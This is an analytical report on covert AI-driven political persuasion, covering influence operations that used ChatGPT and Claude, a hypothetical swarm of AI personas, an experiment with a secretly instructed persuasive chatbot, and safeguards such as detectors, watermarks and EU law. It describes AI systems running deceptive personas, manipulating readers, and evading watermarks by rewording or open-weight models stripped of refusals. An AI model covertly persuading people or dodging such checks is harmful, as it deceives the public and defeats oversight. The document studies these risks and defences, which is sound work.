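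Some of the fakes drew responses from public officials. During protests in Bolivia, the group released an audio clip in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Peru, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A local outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

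The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

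The operators of both campaigns wrote for broad audiences, such as Bolivians worried about their water or readers interested in the Middle East, and their comments and fakes don't seem to have been replies tailored to individual people. OpenAI found that campaigns which placed stories in established outlets reached more people than those which relied on fake social media accounts. A published article reaches the outlet's existing readers, whereas the operator of a fake account has to find readers one thread at a time.

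The evidence that the campaigns had an effect consists of fact-checks, official denials and one politician's reaction. It shows that the stories spread, but not how many people believed them. The operators' own reports are less reliable, because the operators took credit for some events they had not caused. OpenAI wrote that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

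### A network for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the documented case closest to reading a post and writing a reply. A commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. Claude wrote the personas' comments in the appropriate languages and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post.

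Claude based these decisions on the persona and the client's political aims. Anthropic doesn't say whether the replies were also tailored to the people who wrote the posts. Even if they weren't, they could have been nearly as persuasive, judging by the controlled experiments on generic replies.

The bot accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or a few hundred for each persona. Engagement can be as slight as liking a stranger's post, which the stranger may never notice. None of the content went viral, but Anthropic thinks the operator wasn't trying for that and preferred long-term engagement that promoted moderate positions. Nobody measured whether the operation changed anyone's opinion.

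Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO reports that it includes nine influence cases, from countries including Russia, Iran and Turkey. Operators created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, then used them to amplify the same political view over a week. The aim was to make the view look widely held, which doesn't require knowing anything about individual readers.

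### What GoLaxy said it could do

Only one prominent case involves a claim of targeting individuals. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, made public documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of a state research institute. The documents run to 399 pages and promote a product called the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). In them, according to a New York Times report preserved by the AI Incident Database, the company explains how precisely it can target individual internet users.

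GoLaxy's system works much like the pipeline that turns a posting history into a reply. According to a summary by Lawfare, the software collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas meant to withstand detection. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. Lawfare also mentions operations aimed at the Hong Kong protests in 2020 and the Taiwanese election in 2024. Firstpost describes data collection on Americans but no direct campaign against them.

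In a 2025 essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, Goldstein and Benson argue that the greatest danger is now propaganda designed "to slip silently into our everyday digital discussions", rather than a flood of falsehoods. They think earlier campaigns, which used generic bots and poor content, probably had little impact.

The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy collected and wanted to build, and of its intention to tailor covert messages to individuals. They are weak evidence that those messages changed any minds because GoLaxy, like Cambridge Analytica, had a product to sell, and a company that hopes to sell propaganda software to a government will describe it as precise and effective. Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing opposed, won the Taiwanese election, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without the operation, so his win doesn't prove that it failed.

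### The warning about swarms

In 2026, researchers warned in *Science* about AI swarms, in which many agents run accounts together. Each agent keeps a persona and remembers its conversations. The agents share plans and adjust them as they go, so they don't need a script from a central operator. The researchers fear that swarms could replace occasional bursts of disinformation with constant manipulation that adapts to its audience. Models that anyone can download make this easier, because no company can cut off access to them.

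An invented example shows how a swarm would differ from the Philippine accounts. For six months, one agent in a town's forum gives advice about tomatoes and another complains about the buses. They sometimes disagree. When the road charge comes up, both cautiously support it, and a third agent says they have changed its mind. If residents respond well to one agent's argument about bus funding, the others start to use it. To other residents, the agents look like familiar neighbours who have reached the same conclusion.

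Parts of a swarm of AI accounts already exist. The network that Anthropic exposed in 2025 used a model to choose what each of its personas did, and current agents are much more capable. A swarm would also make it easier to reach people, since accounts that have been useful for months are more likely to have readers than blank profiles.

The main reason for doubt is that the behaviour that earns an agent trust also limits its chances to persuade. An agent that mostly discusses tomatoes has few chances to mention the road charge, and if it argues for the charge constantly, its neighbours will notice. Covert persuaders on other platforms face the same problem, which greatly reduced their effect in the eight-week chatbot experiment. Even so, a swarm can succeed without each agent being persuasive if residents overestimate how many of their neighbours support the charge. The experiment couldn't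 test this because it used one assistant per person.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the eight-week experiment by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla, one open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as covert persuasion did. The researchers had built a chatbot for everyday use, and they invited almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips, which gave them time to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

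- For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody.
- For 1,106 people, it had no such instructions.
- The other 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but after eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert assistant could raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could give a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income to give the assistant the best chance of success, since few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday questions lead to it.

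Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a five-point scale, these effects were 0.05 and 0.49 points. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot. Covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

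One reason for the gap is that many users never saw the message. The covert assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every participant's version to create more chances for it to come up. By the end, 40% of the group had still never seen it mentioned, even though participants were paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

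The message was also weak when it did arrive. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those who were reached because of the instructions:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

That is still less than a fifth of 0.36. The tenfold gap is therefore made up of a factor of about two because some people were not exposed to the message, and a factor of about five because the message was weaker. In conversations that mentioned basic income, the covert assistant wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 for the open assistant.

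The effect may have faded in people who read the argument weeks before the final survey, which could explain part of the factor of five. Among those who had a suitable conversation within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on people reached was about 0.14 standard deviations. This is only a hint of fading, because they weren't a random group. More frequent exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but they didn't change their minds any more than that group did.

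When Kalla's team tested the same two models beforehand in open conversations about basic income, the models moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Most of that effect was lost with the covert assistant because it was more restrained. Its users still rated it slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

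### How a forum reply differs from a chatbot

The biggest obstacle to political persuasion by a chatbot is that it has to wait for the user to raise the subject. Kalla's team cites Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. Replies on a political forum avoid this problem because the poster has already chosen the topic and usually given an opinion. A 200-word reply arguing against that opinion doesn't look suspicious, since other members argue the same way.

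An operator also has less to lose than a company that secretly steers its chatbot. The company could lose customers if they find out, while the operator can abandon an exposed account and open another.

But the chatbot has its user's full attention, and participants had weeks to learn to trust it. A forum reply comes from a stranger and may be one of thirty. The poster may have already left, or may resent being contradicted in public. If the poster reads the reply carefully, its effect is probably closer to that of the open conversation than to that of a passing remark by an assistant. Averaged over everyone the operator hopes to reach, the effect could be smaller than either, because many of them will never see the reply.

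### From readers to a population

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people read a message, how much it changes their views and how long the change lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. In a smaller test by Kalla's team, in which an assistant presented social media favourably, about 60% remained after three weeks (0.101 of 0.168 standard deviations). But most of the gain in Crabtree and colleagues' study of prejudice had faded within a week, so 40% after a month is a reasonable middle figure.

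Suppose 5% of a population reads a reply, it moves readers 10 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, and 40% of that lasts. The average shift in the population is

0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Scenario | Share who read it | Shift among readers (points) | Share that lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reply | 5% | 10 | 40% | 0.20 |
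| Tailored reply | 5% | 10.43 | 40% | 0.21 |
| Twice as many readers | 10% | 10 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Replies read just before a vote | 5% | 10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Readers who only skim | 5% | 2 | 40% | 0.04 |

If tailoring adds 0.43 points to a reply's effect, as it did in the largest experiment, an operator reaching 5% of the population could get the same improvement by reaching 5.2% with a generic reply. Unless tailoring is much more effective on forums than in conversations, an operator with limited time would gain more from finding readers than from tailoring replies.

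Ten points is a generous estimate for a forum reply, since the untailored conversations in that experiment took about nine minutes and moved people 8.5 points. Reaching 5% of a country is also hard. In a country with 50 million adults, that means 2.5 million readers, or 12,500 replies if 200 different people read each one. The 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment wrote 1,783 comments, so at their pace it would take about 240 accounts. Some operators have had that many, but 200 attentive readers per reply is a lot to expect when their comments rarely get a single like.

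A shift of 0.2 points is too small to notice in most debates, but it can decide a close vote. In Kalla's experiment, the open conversation moved people by about 12 points when converted to a 0–100 scale, and moved the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. At that very rough rate, a 0.2-point shift in agreement would add about 0.35 percentage points of support, enough to pass a ballot measure heading for 49.8%. The rate would be lower in an election between well-known candidates, where more people have made up their minds. Other campaigns will also be pushing in the opposite direction.

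The concentration of readers matters even more. If the same 2.5 million readers all lived in districts with a tenth of the population, half the residents there would have read a reply, and average opinion in those districts would move by 2 points. The average shift in opinion also doesn't measure the effect of an operation aimed at a few hundred legislators or journalists, which is one reason to take GoLaxy's profiles of members of Congress seriously.

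### Small effects or hidden ones

There is little evidence that covert AI accounts have changed opinion on a large scale, and people interpret this in two ways.

Simon sees limits because attention is scarce and settled views are hard to shift. Past campaigns support him. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls six fake networks from China and Iran that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections, which her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory helped to analyse. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% got no likes. She warns that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". Those networks predate the widespread use of chatbots, but better writing doesn't help a tweet that nobody sees. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, while their influence on public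 opinion remains in question.

The other interpretation is that nobody has found the successful operations. Linvill points out that the Russian operators were caught partly because they had ChatGPT write their reports, and more careful operators would leave fewer traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly seem to use several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the work. An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own computers leaves no record with any AI company.

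This could distort the evidence badly. Suppose 20 of 100 operations succeed, and investigators expose half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They would expose 40 failures and 2 successes, and conclude that about 5% of operations succeed when the true figure is 20%. The bias can also run the other way, because a story that spreads widely attracts attention. The fake clip about La Paz's water, for example, prompted a government denial. And the difficulty of finding hidden successes doesn't show that they exist, since someone could make the same argument if every operation had failed.

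The right interpretation depends on the size of the effect. If opinion scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, two polls of about 400 people each, one before an operation and one after, would usually detect a 5-point shift in a population, though they couldn't show what caused it. Detecting a 0.2-point shift would take about 245,000 people in each poll. The lack of visible impact is therefore fairly good evidence against large, lasting shifts in national opinion, but almost no evidence against shifts of a fraction of a point.

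Overestimating these operations can also do harm. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. DiResta notes that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including the effect of data centres on electricity prices. Many real people worry about their electricity bills, and if politicians dismiss them as Chinese bots, that will distort the debate more than the posts from those 200 accounts could.

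Smaller effects would be much easier to detect if researchers knew who had seen a fake account's replies. In the example above, readers still differ from everyone else by 4 points after a month, and researchers could detect that difference by surveying about 600 readers and 600 non-readers. The two groups would have to be similar in other ways, which is difficult to ensure because people choose which threads to open. But platforms have records of which users viewed a thread before a fake account replied to it and which viewed it afterwards. Comparing those two groups would be much closer to a fair test than counting likes.

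## Safeguards and their limits

After people have read a covert reply, records of who viewed the thread can help researchers measure its effects. Other safeguards act earlier, when someone profiles the reader, a model writes the reply, an account posts it, or the reader comes across it.

An invented case helps test these safeguards. A man who supports the road charge sees the woman's post against it. He isn't working for anyone, and he doesn't pay to promote his reply. He gives a model her old comments and asks for the argument most likely to move her. The model writes as a fellow carer who drives his wife to dialysis, and the man pastes the reply into the thread under a pseudonym. Almost none of the safeguards described below would stop him, though they would work better against a campaign doing the same with 200 accounts.

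### Protecting posting histories

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data that reveal someone's political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The ban also covers inferences. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian rule that put the names of officials' partners online, the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name is sensitive data if it reveals a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a model's guess that a commenter is conservative is sensitive data, even if it is based on comments that don't mention politics.

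An exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. If the woman had written that she votes conservative, the man could rely on this exception. It is much harder to argue that she made public what a model inferred from a hundred of her remarks about other things. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, but the court has read that exemption narrowly when people publish information about others online.

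A person whose data is used to personalise an AI reply is unlikely to find out. The GDPR entitles them to see their data and object to its use, but they would have to know whom to ask. The rules work better against companies, which have offices and servers that a regulator can inspect, as the UK Information Commissioner's Office did with Cambridge Analytica.

Limits on scraping do little to stop someone from profiling a single person. Reddit has charged for large-scale access to its data since 2023, which makes it more expensive to profile a million people. But the Zurich accounts used only a poster's last 100 posts and comments, which anyone can copy by hand.

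Users can do a little to protect themselves from profiling. Since 2025, Reddit has let them hide their posts and comments from their profile pages. This would defeat a simple program that reads profiles, but the comments stay visible in their original threads, and a search may still find them. Hiding a history also protects covert accounts, because ordinary members can no longer check a profile for contradictions, such as a man who mentions his wife but said he was single a month earlier. Deleting old comments doesn't remove copies that others have archived, and planting false details barely hindered the profiling agent that Paleka's team tested.

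### What developers forbid

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic loosened its rules a month earlier to allow more ordinary political work, but kept its bans on deceiving or targeting voters.

A model can't easily enforce such rules by reading one request. "Help me answer this woman, who drives her husband to hospital" could come from a manipulator or from a neighbour who wants to be considerate. Asking for an invented dialysis patient is more suspicious, but the man could leave that out of his request and add the sick wife to the reply himself. Training a model to make only accurate claims would not help either if all the reply's claims about the road charge are true.

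Developers are more likely to notice a customer who requests 1,000 tailored replies, each with a different persona, than one who makes a single request, which looks innocent. Anthropic could expose the network for hire because the network's operator had used Claude to run it.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, alongside risks such as cyberattacks. It dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version and left the problem to its usage policies, its rules for how models behave and its investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold applies to models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes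 situations and cause severe harm.

OpenAI's choice is defensible for forum replies, because models can already write persuasive ones and the risk depends on who uses the models and how. But it makes protection depend on investigations that outsiders can't check. Google DeepMind's threshold gives the company a reason to measure manipulation before it releases a model, although no single reply, and probably no ordinary network of fake accounts, would come close to causing severe harm.

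Refusals matter less when the sender can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Zurich researchers used one for some of their drafts. Nobody monitors a model on the sender's own computer, and the sender can train it not to refuse. Such models may be less persuasive, but a sender can make up some of the difference by picking the best of several drafts, which helped Llama models more than commercial ones in the largest experiment on AI persuasion. Refusals don't stop a determined sender, but they are still useful because they keep careless or lazy senders from using the best models.

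### Checking that an account is human

Social Media Today reported that, after the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would need to know whether its users were human, but not their names. The main measures came in March 2026. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) lists a label for permitted automated accounts, continued removal of spam and bots, and selective checks that a human runs an account. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the label appears on account profiles and that developers can register their bots to receive it.

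A covert operator won't register, so Reddit's checks matter more. TechSpot reports that Reddit checks an account only when it notices signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting. The user then confirms on their own device that they are human, for example with Face ID, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman as expecting the checks only in "rare" cases.

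The man would pass these checks because he is human and posts at human speed. A face scan can show that a person is holding the phone, but not who wrote the comment. The checks are more of a nuisance for someone running 200 accounts, though an employee could probably handle an occasional prompt. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises Reddit for checking only accounts it already suspects, and cites a seller who offers upvotes at $0.02 each. At that price, buying 20 upvotes to push the reply up the page would cost 40 cents, provided Reddit didn't discard them.

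Reddit also uses language models to look for coordinated activity. According to company figures in InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026), Reddit catches about 25,000 new bot-written posts and comments a day, and users' exposure to spam fell by 20% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The figures cover spam, most of which is cruder than a tailored political reply, and they leave out whatever Reddit missed.

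Reddit removed most of the Zurich accounts, so a platform can find covert persuaders, though perhaps only after they have posted a lot. Networks of accounts are easier to catch than individuals because the accounts tend to post at related times, support each other or share technical traces. The man has only one account, so he leaves no such pattern.

Reddit could go further and ask everyone for an identity document. That would make it much harder to run 200 accounts, although a real person posting AI-written replies from their own account would still pass the check. It would also put off people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as an employee who wants to discuss their employer's politics or someone testing a view that would upset their family. Even if an outside company did the checking and told Reddit only that a user was human, users would have to trust that company with their documents.

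### Detecting AI text

Software can also examine the comment itself, but when people write most of the comments, even a small error rate means that many human comments are wrongly flagged. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after finding that it recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If AI wrote 1,000 of a forum's 100,000 daily comments, that detector would catch 260 of them and wrongly flag 8,910 human ones. Later detectors are far better, at least on long texts. But one that caught 90% of AI comments and flagged only 1% of human ones would still wrongly flag 990 comments while catching 900.

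A watermark, a hidden pattern that the developer builds into a model's output, can do better. One method secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each word and nudges the model towards the favoured half. In a 200-word human comment, about 100 words will be favoured ones by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1.

If the nudge raises the share to 70%, the AI's comment has about 140 favoured words, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the human average. Almost no human comment would contain that many by chance.

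If the man has another program replace half of the words, the share of favoured words falls to about 60%, or 120 words, which is only 2.8 standard deviations above average. A forum that set its threshold there would catch about half of such comments and wrongly flag about one human comment in 430, or 230 a day in the example. A 50-word reply has the same problem even without rewording, because 35 favoured words out of 50 is also 2.8 standard deviations above average.

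EU law now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt providers of open-source components, including models, that aren't complete AI systems. Someone can download such a model and use it to write replies with no watermark.

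### Warning the reader

A reader who is on guard may still resist a covert reply that gets through. In two experiments in September 2026, Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Both models argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Everyone had at least three exchanges with the model. The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 in the second, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.053). In the pooled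 data from both experiments, which included a version of the warning that also revealed which side the AI would take, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

The warning had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7, so any loss was probably small. But trust in AI is not the same as willingness to accept accurate information from it. Orchinik and Rand did not test how the warning affects beneficial persuasion, such as correcting a false belief, and leave that to future work. This is a concern because telling people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made its truthful corrections less effective in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

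It is also hard to know where a forum should put such a warning. The participants read it just before talking to something they knew was AI. The woman believes she is reading a reply from another carer, so a warning about chatbots may seem irrelevant to her. A forum could instead warn readers above every thread that any reply might come from an AI trying to change their minds. But if that halved the influence of all 30 replies to her post, it would weaken 29 honest replies as well as the covert one. The warning might also lose its effect once people had seen it many times.

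### Which laws apply

The rules below were all in force by December 2026. The table compares the man acting alone with a campaign or a hired operator.

| Rule | Applies since | The man acting alone | A campaign or hired operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5: ban on manipulative techniques | February 2025 | No | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: AI must identify itself | August 2026 | No, because he posts the reply himself | Yes, if software posts the replies |
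| EU AI Act, Article 50: label on AI text about public affairs | August 2026 | No, because his use is personal | Yes, unless an accountable editor has reviewed the text |
| EU political advertising regulation (2024/900) | October 2025 | No | Probably, including unpaid posts by a party's own staff |
| California's bot disclosure law | July 2019 | No, because he posts the reply himself | Only for automated accounts that deceive people to influence a vote or a sale |

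The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act probably doesn't cover his case, because it applies only if several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of an AI system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. But the guidelines mainly concern physical, psychological and financial harm, and being persuaded to support a road charge is none of these.

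The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes the same point about politics in general, saying that political profiling could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, so a tendency to feel guilty wouldn't count. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But about a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action.

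Article 50 addresses the problem more directly. Its guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems that must tell people they are AI. Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. This is useful because knowing a chatbot's purpose reduces its influence far more than knowing that it is AI. But the duty covers only direct interaction, so it doesn't apply when a person reviews the AI's text and sends it as their own side of a conversation. The Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty, so a campaign can't avoid it by having an employee glance at a queue of automated replies.

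A different part of Article 50 requires whoever uses the AI to label AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The guidelines interpret this to include opinions on local politics, and a reply that anyone can read would normally count as published. The label is required even if nobody paid for the reply, as when a party's own staff post it. A campaign can leave off the label if a competent person checks the substance of the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. But the name and contact details of whoever takes responsibility should be public, which defeats the purpose of a covert account.

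The man is exempt because the Act does not cover purely personal, non-professional use. A May 2026 draft of the guidelines would have narrowed this exemption. Conventus Law reported that, under that draft, someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy could not have relied on it. The final version contains no such limit in its discussion of personal use, and its examples of exempt activity include individuals who spread deepfakes on social media.

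The Zurich experiment might have been exempt too. The Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the guidelines apply this exclusion to Article 50, with the example of a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. Ethics rules and data protection law would still have applied, and most of the complaints were about these.

The labelling rules may also miss agents' likes. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warned that people could mistake agents' likes and shares for genuine opinion, and found it unclear whether the Act required labels on them. The July guidelines exclude agents' actions from the marking duty if those actions contain no AI-generated content, which seems to cover likes. An operator could therefore use unmarked likes to make a view look more popular than it is.

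The political advertising regulation covers messages that a party's own staff prepare, even if nobody pays to place them, but not political views that people express in a personal capacity. For online advertising, it allows targeting with personal data only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use, and it bans profiling based on political opinions. A party that scraped the woman's comments to choose an advertisement for her would break these rules. The regulation is harder to apply to a tailored reply, because everyone in the thread can see the reply and the regulation mainly governs who is shown a message.

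California's law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a vote in an election. It applies only to accounts that run almost entirely without a person, and an operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot. If the city council decides on the road charge without a public vote, the law probably wouldn't cover even a fully automated reply.

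People who want to deceive their readers won't label their replies, whatever the rules require. But the labelling rules still give authorities grounds to fine the company behind an operation once investigators have exposed it. The maximum fine under Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### What the rules cost honest speakers

Rules against covert persuasion can hinder open campaigning without stopping the covert kind. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in 2025 and blamed its new regulation on political advertising. Small parties that had bought labelled advertisements lost a way to reach voters, but the change did not affect people running fake accounts.

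In 1995, the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned unsigned election leaflets. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 under the law for handing out leaflets against a school tax. The man in the thread is also an unpaid citizen arguing anonymously about a local tax, but unlike McIntyre, he has invented a sick wife. A law that forced him to identify himself would also have forced McIntyre to give her name.

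Tailored dialogue can also do good. A chatbot that answers a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory can weaken the belief, and someone who writes poorly in the local language can use a model to join a debate that would otherwise exclude them. Labels probably wouldn't do much harm to these uses, since they barely change how persuasive policy arguments are, though members might ignore or insult anyone whose comments were labelled. Warnings about manipulation are riskier, because they can make people resist good arguments too.

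The exemption for personal use protects both the struggling writer and the man who invented a wife. Without it, millions of people would have to label comments that a model had helped them write, and the man would ignore the rule. A ban on invented experiences would target what he did wrong more directly, but courts would have to decide whether strangers' life stories were true. It would also face constitutional problems in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2012 struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals.

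Rules on organised networks avoid most of these problems. A duty to disclose who runs and pays for 200 accounts would not affect McIntyre, and an organisation of that size has invoices, staff and login records that investigators can find. The man could still post his reply. That gap is tolerable if he is one of thirty people taking part, but serious if thousands start doing the same.
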